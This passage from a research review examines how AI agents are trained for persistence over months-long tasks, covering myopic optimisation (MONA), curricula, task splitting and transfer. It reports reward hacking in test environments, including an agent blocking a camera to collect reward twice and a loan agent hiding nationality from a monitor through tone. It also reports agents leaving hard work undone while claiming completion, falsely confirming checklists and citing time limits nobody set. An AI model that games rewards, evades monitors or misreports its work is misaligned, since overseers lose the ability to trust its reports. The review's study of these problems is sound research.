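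The third environment was a small grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while MONA agents pushed in one box and stopped. An agent that already blocked the camera every time also unlearned the trick when trained with MONA, so MONA had changed what training reinforced, rather than only keeping agents from discovering the trick.

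These tasks are good tests of whether cutting off later reward prevents a planned cheat. They are weak evidence about training for months of work, because the language-model tasks had two steps and the grid task allowed at most fifty. None of the tasks had setbacks like the delivery agent's failed fixes and unanswered messages, after which an agent has to decide whether to keep trying.

### What short-sighted training costs

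MONA almost always gets less measured reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. This was a good thing in the programming and loan tasks, where the extra reward came from cheating, but when the reward is accurate, getting less of it means doing the task less well. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer who approved moves in advance would probably not have taught the program to play it.

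Two theoretical results give reason to be less pessimistic. If the approval matches the value function of an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it matches an expert's value function and optimisation is perfect, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because each of its actions is the best one available assuming the expert takes over afterwards.

This is promising for training persistence. An experienced engineer who would normally try a third fix can recognise that it is worth trying, and her approval can teach this to an agent that would have stopped. But the result assumes she knows the true chance of success after each possible step, and a real engineer can only estimate it.

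Estimates needn't be perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in the grid, the agent behaved as intended less consistently, but letting it optimise over somewhat more steps still gave good results. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to solve the task, and longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. The delivery agent's trainers could make the same compromise by optimising over a day of hourly ratings instead of a single hour.

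Someone has to produce the approval, and a learned judge may give the agent too little guidance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast in the grid and then tested learned approval in a pilot. The hacking didn't return, but the agent optimised too little. A judge that prevents hacking but leaves the agent mediocre wouldn't supply the persistence the delivery project needs.

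In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, gave a reason to expect more from human judges. He finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and he often recognizes that a student's idea is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it. An agent that learned from his approval could therefore become a better researcher than he is.

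Filan, who follows computer Go, thought even the move 37 example was less damaging than it looks. Lee Sedol and the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously once they saw it. People needed to look about ten moves ahead to see the point of some unusual opening moves that later programs introduced, and a game typically lasts about 200 moves. He proposed training a Go program on approval from an amateur-level player to see how far it could surpass its judge. This experiment would measure how much performance is lost by using MONA much better than argument can.

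Looking ten moves ahead in Go is fairly easy because the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. The delivery agent's judge may have to predict what happens two months after someone adds a log, in a company where carriers change their systems and managers don't answer.

### Rewarding the appearance of effort

An agent trained on a judge's ratings can learn to look hard-working. It can produce a long report, a confident summary, dozens of messages and a steady stream of code changes, and the judge may struggle to tell whether any of this helps achieve the goal.

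Suppose an agent that spends an hour looking for the hidden cause of failed deliveries finds it one time in twenty. The judge gives 9 out of 10 when the agent finds the cause and 5 when it doesn't, because a careful search that found nothing looks much like a careless one. The judge gives 7 for an hour of work on a tidy progress report. Searching then averages 5.2, so training teaches the agent to write reports. If the judge could recognise a careful search and gave it 8 even when it found nothing, searching would average about 8.1 and training would favour it.

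MONA doesn't prevent this, because writing an empty report takes only one step. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't stop single-step reward hacking, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test. MONA can even make the judge's mistakes matter more. In ordinary training, the month-six result would eventually count in favour of the searches, however weakly. MONA passes no reward back from month six, so an hour of searching never earns more than 5 unless it finds something within that hour.

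Lindner argued that cheating within a single step is easier to detect because the agent has fewer ways to mislead, which is a reason to keep steps short. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately. This advice is hard to apply to the delivery agent. The overseer can read an hour of its work, but that is often too little to show whether a line of investigation makes sense. A week shows more of the plan but contains 1,000 or more actions.

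The programming experiment also depended on which tests the judge favoured. Filan pointed out that trivial tests would score just as well in the first step if the rating model scored only correctness, since trivial tests are correct. MONA would then give the agent no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the agent probably wouldn't start out writing such tests, and that the rating model, though instructed to rate only correctness, probably also gave more thorough tests higher scores. The researchers didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removes the later reward for writing easy tests, but the judge still has to rate good tests at least slightly higher. Similarly, the delivery agent's judge has to rate a real search higher than a convincing imitation of one.

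Detailed instructions may not be enough for a judge to catch a problem. In the loan experiment, a monitoring model read everything the agent wrote and rated every summary from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, using a rubric that described five points on the scale. The average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1, even while the ordinary agent was conveying nationality through its tone.

The agent might have hidden nationality even without the penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still expressed it only through tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. A misleading appearance can therefore come from a model's existing habits, which a judge can't correct if it doesn't notice them.

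A rubric for the delivery agent would work best if it scored habits that leave evidence. The judge could ask whether the agent tested its fix on past orders, whether it followed up on messages older than two days, and whether its report lists the failures it can't yet explain. These questions cover a good part of persistence and are much easier to answer than which investigation will succeed. The agent could still game them, for instance by sending the manager a pointless reminder every other day. The rubric would also need to reward a justified stop. An agent that shows the carrier is responsible for the remaining failures and then stops produces no further activity to rate, so a judge that rewards activity will teach it to keep going.

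### How much should a judge know about the outcome?

Judges would make fewer of these mistakes if they could see where the work leads. To discourage flattery, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed showing judges a simulated outcome of an AI's actions. But basing approval on outcomes can bring back the multi-step cheating that MONA removes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led that copy to use nationality in its decisions. The agent was still rewarded for influencing the next step, even though it wasn't cooperating with its future self.

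Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The table applies them to the delivery project.

| How the judge arrives at a rating | In the delivery project | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | An engineer asks whether the new logs would help her find the next cause | She rejects good steps that she wouldn't know how to follow up |
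| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | She approves an unfamiliar diagnostic method because she can see why it would help | She overrates work that only looks useful |
| Asks a stronger predictor | Traders bet on the failure rate in month six | They expect it to fall because of a trick, and the price doesn't reveal the trick |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality | She takes over a copy of the project | The agent's notes nudge her into completing a trick without realising it |
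| Lets the AI finish in a simulator | A copy of the agent works through the simulated months | Tricks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| Lets the AI finish in reality | The trainers wait until month six | This is the same as ordinary outcome training |

In the language model experiments, the judges predicted how useful a step would be without seeing what followed. Farquhar and colleagues expect that this will often be the right choice.

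Filan noticed that a judge with partial foresight can be worse than one with none. The delivery agent, for example, lowers its failure rate by holding back orders with awkward addresses. A judge who doesn't foresee this effect sees an odd decision and gives it no credit, and a judge who fully understands it disapproves. But a judge who correctly predicts that the failure rate will fall, without knowing why, will approve. Lindner agreed that this would be a problem but thought such judges would be rare, apart from mechanisms such as prediction markets. They may be less rare on a project with 36,000 actions, where it is often easier to forecast a number than to trace its cause.

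### Audits, better judges and late corrections

Trainers could discourage empty reports by auditing some of the work. Suppose exaggerating a report adds 1 point to an hour's rating, an engineer audits one hour in fifty, and she detects exaggeration half the time. She catches one exaggerated hour in a hundred, so the penalty has to exceed 100 points to make exaggeration lower the total score on average. Penalties this large and rare make training very noisy, because even if each of the sixteen attempts in a group contains one exaggerated hour, there is an 85% chance that she catches none of them.

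The audits are more useful for correcting the judge, because the corrected judge rates every later hour differently. Auditing one hour in fifty still means about 29 audits per project, which is manageable. But an audit helps only if it uses information the judge didn't have. An engineer who rereads the same confident summary will probably make the same mistake as the judge. If she comes back in month three, she can see whether anyone used the logs, but she may also see a lower failure rate and approve of whatever the agent did to get it, so she would need to work out how the rate fell.

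Giving the judge more time and better tools is a stronger remedy when the agent's claims can be checked. If the agent reports that a fix prevents 200 failures a week, a judge with access to the code can run the fix on last month's orders. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could draw on whole research projects, since a rating can take longer during training than when the agent is working. The judge's time soon becomes a limit, because an engineer who spent a day on each of the 1,440 hours would need 1,440 days to rate one project. She would have to rate a sample and train a model to imitate her, and the model's ratings may not reflect everything she noticed.

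A model judge could use the same tools at much lower cost. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information, so a model that only rereads the agent's account is a poor substitute for one that runs the code. Even a judge that runs the code can't test everything that matters in a six-month project. For example, no tool can establish in month two that another week of searching is worthwhile.

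Trainers eventually need the results of finished projects to check a judge's ratings and correct those that proved too high. If a project's average rating correlates at 0.3 with its final result, about 45 finished projects would be enough for the correlation to be twice its standard error. This would show that the ratings carry some information about results, but not whether the judge overrates reports or underrates logging. Finding that out would take many more projects or a close study of each one.

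Timing is a bigger problem. At one update an hour, the trainers would make over 4,000 updates in the six months before they learned how the first projects ended. By then, the agent could have become very good at exploiting a mistake in the ratings that the trainers had only just discovered. To limit this, they would have to train much less between corrections, losing some of the speed that made ratings attractive.

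Even so, a few late outcomes are probably more useful for correcting a judge than for training an agent directly. Although a single project's outcome can't show which of its 36,000 actions deserved credit, it can show that a whole class of the judge's confident forecasts was wrong, and the correction applies to every agent the judge rates afterwards. But if past agents raised their final scores by a trick, such as holding back difficult orders, a judge trained only on those scores would learn to reward it. People therefore have to check how projects succeeded before adding them to the judge's training data.

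The trainers should also keep some finished projects out of that data. Chen and colleagues warn that the training and evaluation signals for long-horizon agents may share assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent that learned from a rubric to write impressive reports will score well when tested with the same rubric, even though the failure rate stays at 4 in 100.

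## Can long effort be built up from short tasks?

If six months of work is too long to reward as a whole, a developer can try to build it out of shorter pieces. A planner could split the job into day-long assignments when the agent runs. Alternatively, the developer could train the model on short tasks and gradually lengthen them, or train it only on short tasks and hope that what it learns carries over to long ones.

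These proposals are easily confused, but they have different consequences for the argument. Splitting a long task into short ones requires no training on long tasks, provided something keeps track of the overall goal. Gradually lengthening the tasks still uses the outcomes of long tasks, though perhaps far fewer of them. Only transfer from short tasks to long ones would directly contradict the premise that sustained effort has to be reinforced by the outcomes of long tasks.

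### Dividing up the delivery project

Suppose a planner agent reads the retailer's logs in week one and finds that half the failures involve a wrong address, a quarter a missed slot and a quarter a lost parcel. The planner divides the six months into 180 one-day assignments for worker agents, and a program checks each result. Each assignment takes about 200 actions, which is much closer to what outcome training can handle than the 36,000 in the whole task.

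Some problems are outside every worker's assignment. Suppose one worker adds flat numbers to the address field so drivers can find the right door, and another sets the label printer to cut off addresses after 60 characters to make room for a larger barcode. Each change passes its own test, but together they remove the postcode from long addresses. Nobody looks for the flaw because no worker is responsible for how the two changes interact.

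The plan can also go out of date. By month three, most of the address failures are gone, but a new carrier has doubled the number of missed slots. The workers keep fixing addresses because the plan from week one lists forty more address assignments and nobody is assigned to question it.

A worker can even pass its check without helping the project. For example, a worker told to halve the number of missed delivery slots could widen each slot from two hours to six. More vans then arrive within their slot, but more customers are out when they come, and some of the undelivered parcels get lost on the way back to the depot.

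A good planner could catch all three problems by testing changes together, comparing the plan with each week's failures, and checking the overall failure rate before closing an assignment. But that planner has to pursue the six-month goal itself. If it makes two decisions per assignment, one to set the work and one to accept it, it makes 360 in total, a hundredth of the original number. This makes credit assignment much easier, but the result still takes six months to arrive. If the planner accepts a failure rate of 3 in 100, the project will stop at that rate, however persistent its workers are.

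Lambert guesses that training improved the component skills of OpenAI's Deep Research and that prompting put them together. If so, the product's long effort is built up partly from short tasks.

### A million moves without a mistake

The most striking result for splitting up a task comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models working alone can usually solve it with five or six disks, but their success rate falls to zero beyond that.

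*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly. MAKER makes a fresh call to a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. The call receives the positions of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy, and returns the next move and the new positions. For each move, MAKER collects answers until one has k more votes than any other. It discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often come from confused reasoning.

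If each answer is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, the chance of getting all s moves right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Lead required (k) | One answer in 1,000 is wrong | One answer in 100 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 0% | 0% |
| 2 votes | 35% | 0% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | Over 99.9% | 98.9% |

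Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the model's error rate was low enough to accept a move once it led by three votes, so the run took more than three million calls. A few moves were unusually hard for the model, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle is easy to split up because all the next call needs to know about the work so far is the positions of the disks and the previous move. The strategy in the prompt then determines the correct move, and two correct answers match exactly, so a program can count the votes. The delivery project is harder to split up because the state of a company doesn't fit in a prompt, nobody has a strategy that guarantees the right next step, and two sensible plans for finding a fault will rarely be identical.

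Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a strategy from having the insight to find one, and their main experiment tests only execution. They also tried having agents vote on how to divide up a problem, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot feasibly be split into such small steps.

MAKER also shows that a system can keep going for a million steps without a persistent model. Each call to the model chooses one move, and an ordinary program then starts the next call, so no call can end the attempt early. This works as long as the next step is known. Voting corrects random mistakes, but it also strengthens any tendency that most of the votes share, so it can make things worse when the decision is whether to continue at all. Suppose a third fix is worth trying, but the model chooses to try it only 40% of the time.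 If an option needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance that the vote favours stopping is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or 77%.

The developer could instead write a loop that keeps the agent working until the failure rate reaches 1 in 100. That would prevent the agent from stopping early, but the loop would never end if the remaining failures came from a carrier's system.

### Lengthening the tasks by degrees

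*h1* chains together school-level maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset, so that each answer supplies a number in the next problem. In one chain, a babysitter's pay sets the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet sets the number of pages in a letter. The model gets a reward only if the final answer is right. A program can calculate that answer from the existing solutions, so long chains need no extra labelling.

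The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. They compared this curriculum with three alternatives that used the same amount of computing. The table shows the percentage of chains each model solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
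| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Practice on single problems hardly helped with chains. The original model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved 69% of two-problem chains if its errors were independent. It solved only 35%. Chains therefore require additional skills, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Even after the curriculum, the model solved 9.8% of five-problem chains, compared with the 47% expected from its accuracy on single problems.

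Training on chains of five problems from the start failed because successes were rare. At a success rate of 3.6%, 56% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain no success. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of the five-problem chains without having practised any. At that rate, only 21% of groups would contain no success, so each stage of the curriculum makes the next one easier to learn from.

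The paper's proof formalises this. Let qⱼ be the chance of getting step j right when all earlier steps are right. The chance of completing h steps is then

sₕ = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₕ

The signal-to-noise ratio of an update from N attempts is proportional to N · sₕ, where sₕ is the success rate, because only successful attempts carry much information. With 100 steps at 90% accuracy per step, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds, so direct training needs a batch of roughly that size. The required batch size therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps.

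A curriculum adds the next step only when the model gets the current one right at least 1 − ε of the time. For the model to finish with an overall success rate of c on a task of H steps, ε has to be about −ln(c)/H, which is 0.7% for 100 steps and a success rate of one half. The model then reaches each new step in at least half of its attempts, so it practices that step regularly. Batches are largest towards the end of each stage, when the remaining failures are rare. Their size grows as 1/ε, and therefore only in proportion to H, and is on the order of 144 attempts in this example.

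A model rewarded for every correct step still can't practise step 60 until it regularly gets through the first 59. It therefore improves from the beginning of the task onwards, much as it does under the curriculum. In this sense, a curriculum with final rewards approaches dense supervision.

The proof assumes that each step has its own set of parameters and that the model doesn't forget earlier steps while learning later ones. Real models can violate both assumptions. Kim and colleagues' small model, for instance, eventually collapsed when training moved back to longer horizons. Growth in proportion to length can also still require a lot of compute. At 36,000 steps, the same calculation gives batches of roughly 52,000 attempts near the end, though partial credit for a lower failure rate would reduce this.

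### Does the order matter?

*R-HORIZON* (2025) also trains a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on chains of maths problems, rewarding only the last answer. Before this training, the model solved 11.8% of chains of eight problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, where all eight answers had to be right. Training on single problems lowered this to 8.4%, while training on chains of two raised it to 21.4%. Training on chains of four, half the length of the test chains, raised it to 50.6%.

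The researchers also trained on a mixture of chains of one to four problems. Averaged over several benchmarks, this scored about 43% on chains, matching training on four-problem chains alone. In *h1*, by contrast, the mixture did much worse than no training.

The likely explanation is how often the models succeeded. *R-HORIZON* used only chains that the model had an expected chance of more than 25% of solving, so its longer chains already produced plenty of rewards. Gradual lengthening seems to help mainly by keeping successes frequent, and a careful choice of tasks can do the same without a strict order. (The collapse of the mixture in *h1* is so large that something else may have gone wrong in that run.)

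### From two hours to six

*KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on tasks that take hours, rather than the minutes that maths chains take. The agent has to read a machine-learning paper and reproduce the research in code. A complete attempt can take about 12 hours and is too long to fit in the model's context.

The researchers first collected thousands of long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained their own 106-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The attempts were too long to use whole, so the researchers cut each one into overlapping pieces and put the part where the agent reads the paper at the start of every piece. The model therefore learned from short stretches of the middle and end of long attempts.

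They then used reinforcement learning in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. When the time ran out, another model scored the code with a detailed rubric, so unfinished work could earn partial credit.

On PaperBench, a benchmark of 20 such tasks, the score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 with imitation, then to 57.3, 58.7 and 62.6 after the three stages of reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore produced 17 of the 24 points gained. It also raised the average length of an attempt from 115 turns to 733 and from 1.5 hours to 8.9.

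This is good evidence that training can make a model work for much longer and get better results by doing so. But the model learned this by copying another model's long attempts, and a developer can't use that method if no existing agent keeps going for long enough. The software that ran the agent also disabled the tool for ending a task during the early part of each attempt, so some of the persistence came from outside the model.

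The effect of the longer time limits is harder to judge because each stage continued from the previous one, so the model with the six-hour limit had also had the most training. Reinforcement learning added little to imitation on other kinds of work. It raised the number of software bugs fixed from 304 to 314 of 500, and the number of hard terminal tasks solved from 7 to 8 of 48. The gain on security tasks was somewhat larger, from 15 to 23 of 300.

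If this approach kept working, the delivery agent's trainers could continue doubling the time limit. Going from six hours to six months takes between nine and ten doublings. With one batch at each length, the sequence would take about a year, half of it spent on the final batch. Twelve full-length updates would take six years, so this would be much faster, but only if one batch at each length is enough. Gradual lengthening therefore weakens the claim that late outcomes are too few and too uninformative, though it still relies on some of them.

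### Training on short tasks alone

Trainers could skip the last stages only if the model could handle tasks longer than any it had practised. Kim and colleagues and *R-HORIZON* both found some transfer of this kind, but other experiments found very little.

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in an invented crafting game, so they knew exactly what was in the models' training data. In the game, the model combines ingredients to make new items until it produces the target item. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, middle-length tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more. The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

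A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of new short tasks, 0.8% of middle-length ones and no long ones. Adding 5% of the middle-length examples to the training data raised the middle-length result to 52%. Long tasks needed more examples than that. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples solved 2.7% of the long tasks, rising to 11.5% with 5% of the long examples added and 78.5% with half of them.

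Being able to do each step wasn't enough, but a fairly small number of longer examples taught the models to combine the steps. These models started with no knowledge of the world or of human writing. A large commercial model has already been trained on text describing many long projects, so it may need fewer examples, or none.

The October 2026 study *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* found a similar drop when a model with ordinary pretraining moved from four-step workflows to longer ones. The same model did far better when the researchers changed what it could see.

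Each step in these workflows produces a table of data, and the prompt normally displays every table so far. When a compact prompt showed the contents of only the tables needed for the next correct step, the model completed all 20 eight-step tasks, up from 5, and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks, up from none. The number of steps alone therefore can't explain the failures. The model had learned to carry out the steps but couldn't reliably pick out which tables it needed as the results accumulated.

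The compact version also gave the model a hint, because the researchers had to know the right step to choose which tables to show. To test how much this mattered, they named the relevant tables in both versions of the prompt. The model then completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with all the tables displayed and 19 with the compact display, so the hint explains only part of the difference. A simple rule that showed only the two newest tables didn't require knowing the right step, but it helped very little, and the model completed at most 4 of 20 tasks.

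The researchers also trained a 27-billion-parameter model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. After imitating only short examples, it completed 26 of 30 short tasks and 5 of 30 long ones. When trained on a mixture of lengths instead, the model chose the demonstrated action more often but completed fewer tasks overall, 27 of 90 compared with 46. The long tasks also involved different kinds of experiment, so the results don't isolate the effect of length, but they suggest that adding long examples doesn't always help.

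### Skill or effort?

Most of these results are about skill, so an agent that fails at one of the tasks may still be trying as hard as it can. The maths chains test whether a model can carry numbers forward, the crafting game tests whether it can plan further ahead, and the workflows test whether it can find the relevant information.

In the workflow study, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on compact prompts, then gave it full prompts and forced an error after four correct steps. In all 50 runs, the model kept trying until it had used its remaining 27 calls, but it never finished the task. A 27-billion-parameter model with no training on these workflows completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with full prompts, even though the system rejected at least one of its calls in every run. So a model can carry on after small setbacks in a task it hasn't trained on. But these setbacks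 were very mild, because the model received an error message and had only two possible actions to choose from, whereas the delivery agent may have to think of a new approach after two months of work.

Imitating correct actions is also a poor test of whether effort transfers. The four-step examples contained no failed attempts, so the model had no examples of recovery to imitate. Its failure on longer workflows is weak evidence about whether a model rewarded for recovering from failures in short tasks would also recover in long ones.

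*R-HORIZON* comes closest to showing a shortage of effort. As the chains of problems grew longer, models often ended their response after answering only some of the problems, even though they had room to continue. They could have been giving up or have lost count of the problems.

A different experiment by Men and colleagues gives some reason to expect effort to transfer. They prepared a model by showing it tasks of all lengths, with equal numbers of good and bad approaches. The good approaches involved working out which ingredients were needed before acting, while the bad ones included picking ingredients straight away. They then rewarded only final success on short potion-making tasks. Afterwards, the model solved 18% of long tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with at most 7.5% before. These long tasks included farming and electronics as well as potions.

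The model already knew the recipes, so the short tasks mainly taught it to choose the more careful approach, which then helped on longer tasks and in other subjects. If persistence is a general habit in the same way, a model with enough skill might learn it from tasks lasting an hour and still show it months into a project. But careful planning is different from persisting after a failure. The bad approach in the crafting game didn't involve giving up, since the agent could keep guessing until it ran out of steps.

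The experiment also shows how much this depends on existing ability. When the researchers prepared a model with twice as many bad approaches as good ones, rewarding success on short tasks still raised its average success rate from 15% to 23%, but its success rate on long tasks stayed at 0.3%. Rewarding success on middle-length or long tasks didn't help, because the model almost never succeeded at them.

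These results show that some skills transfer to longer tasks, though often only after a little practice at greater length. Whether effort transfers too is mostly untested. To test this, researchers could train a model on hour-long tasks where the first two fixes fail and the model is free to stop, then give it day-long tasks made up of steps it can already do, with similar failures late in the day. If it stopped less often than an otherwise similar model trained without those failures, it would have learned from the short tasks to persist for longer than it had practised.

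## Do current models stop trying too early?

If the worry about late rewards is right, a trained agent will stop before it reaches the best result it can. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described agents doing something like this in the post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He drew mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

### Everything except the hard parts

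When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a large, loosely specified task, it fairly consistently left part of the work undone and reported that it had finished. Its final message often listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and left out or played down the unfinished parts. These were usually the trickier ones, where nobody could see at a glance whether the work was complete.

In one case, he wanted to make a program asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting, and to allow interruptions at various points. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, added no interruptions and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because the code in use hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

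When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the model answered that it hadn't. He then told it explicitly to remove the old versions. It did only part of that and again didn't mention what it had left undone.

Opus 4.5 tended to stop like this near the end of its context window, the 200,000 tokens it could attend to at once. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to stop after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. It left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, which Greenblatt attributes mostly to the larger window.

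The models also gave poor reasons for stopping, such as time limits that nobody had set. Greenblatt eventually required Opus 4.5 to confirm that it had completed a checklist before it could exit, but it sometimes claimed to have done so when it hadn't. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent too long on unproductive checks.

Greenblatt says AIs seem to "barely try at all" on work that is very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. He expects this to have partly separate causes.

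These claims come from one researcher's experience, and he gives no controlled rates for most of them. His tasks were also unusual, since many were hard to check and close to the limit of what the models could do, and he often ran agents for long periods without supervision. He expects the problems to be much rarer when someone works closely with a model on ordinary programming. Other users told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

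### When stopping early scores better

Greenblatt suspects the models learned these habits from the way developers scored hard-to-check tasks in training. If a grader often overlooks an omission but notices a failed attempt, a model scores better by skipping the parts it might get wrong and not mentioning them. This effect would be stronger if training penalized length, or if the training software cut attempts off at the context limit and counted them as failures.

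An example with invented numbers shows how these causes combine. Suppose an agent has finished everything except one hard part, and the grader gives 1 to work that looks complete and 0.5 to work in which it detects a gap or failure.

If the agent stops and implies that it has finished, and the grader notices a fraction d of omissions, the expected score is

1 − 0.5d

If the agent continues, suppose it has a 70% chance of completing the hard part, and the grader always notices when it tries and fails. There is also a 5% chance that the attempt hits the context limit and scores 0, and the extra length costs 0.02. The expected score is then

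0.95 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5) − 0.02 ≈ 0.79

The agent could also stop and admit that a part is missing, which always scores 0.5.

| Omissions the grader notices | Stop and imply completion | Stop and admit the gap | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

Continuing scores best only if the grader detects more than about 43% of omissions. That threshold would be 30% with no length penalty and no risk of a cut-off. It rises to about 80% if the remaining part is harder and the agent has only a 30% chance of completing it, which would explain why the models skip the harder parts. If the chance of success stays at 70% but the risk of a cut-off rises to 30%, the threshold is 85%, which would explain why they stop as the context fills up.

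A model never scores better by admitting the gap than by hiding it, unless the grader penalises concealment separately. Training on these scores could therefore teach a model to stop early and write a misleading report about it.

None of this depends on how late the reward arrives. The grader could score the work within a minute and still train the agent to stop early. A reward based on the delivery failure rate in month six would arrive very late, but it would count every failure the agent had left unfixed. So if Greenblatt is right, the models stop early because of what developers rewarded, and stopping early is not direct evidence that late rewards are too few or too uninformative.

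Delayed reward may still contribute indirectly to early stopping. Developers need graders partly because the real results of long work are slow and expensive to obtain, and a grader can reward the appearance of effort. If so, better graders might fix the problem without any training on six-month outcomes.

Greenblatt inferred these causes from how the models behave, and the post describes no training experiment that tests them. He is unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers scored their current training tasks perfectly.

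### Trying hard and still failing

A model might also leave long tasks unfinished because it isn't able to finish them. Several features of long tasks could defeat an agent that never stops trying:

- They are often loosely defined, so the agent has to judge what matters and what counts as finished.
- They may require specialised knowledge that the model lacks.
- They take more steps, which gives the agent more chances to make a random error.
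- They fill the context with the model's own output, which may look unlike its training data and contain mistakes that lead to further mistakes.
- They require the agent to manage time and other resources, including deciding when to abandon a failing approach.

Some of what looks like poor effort could come from these weaknesses. A model may stop because it can't tell how long its work is taking and wrongly concludes that it has run out of time, or because it misunderstands a loose specification and believes it has finished. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* treats stopping too early as a reasoning failure, in which an agent loses track of a long sequence of steps and relies on unchecked assumptions about its progress.

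Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to make one. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

All but the two smallest models got the first step right every time. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so a fixed error rate doesn't fully explain the decline.

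The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong answers. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the model made by turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. The largest models handled a long record almost perfectly when its answers were correct, but still got worse when it contained errors.

Performance can fall as tasks get longer even when the model cannot give up, so a low score on a long task is poor evidence of low effort. But this result applies less clearly to current agents, because "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not show self-conditioning. The thinking versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 additions in a single turn.

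The experiment also doesn't explain why a model would report unfinished work as complete and then admit the gap as soon as someone asks, as in the asynchronous code example. Greenblatt describes a similar case where a model displayed a dataset with an obvious flaw but mentioned the flaw only when he asked whether there were any problems. In both cases, the question may have prompted the model to look.

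### More than half the allowance unused

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) has since measured early stopping on newer models, using 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. A rule-based program first completed each task to show that it was possible and to measure how much text the necessary tool calls involved. This text ranged from about 64,000 tokens to about a million per task. Each agent could make more tool calls than the program had needed.

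The table shows the average share of a task's goals that each model met and the share of tasks it completed in full.

| Model | Goals met, shortest tasks | Goals met, longest tasks | Tasks completed, shortest | Tasks completed, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
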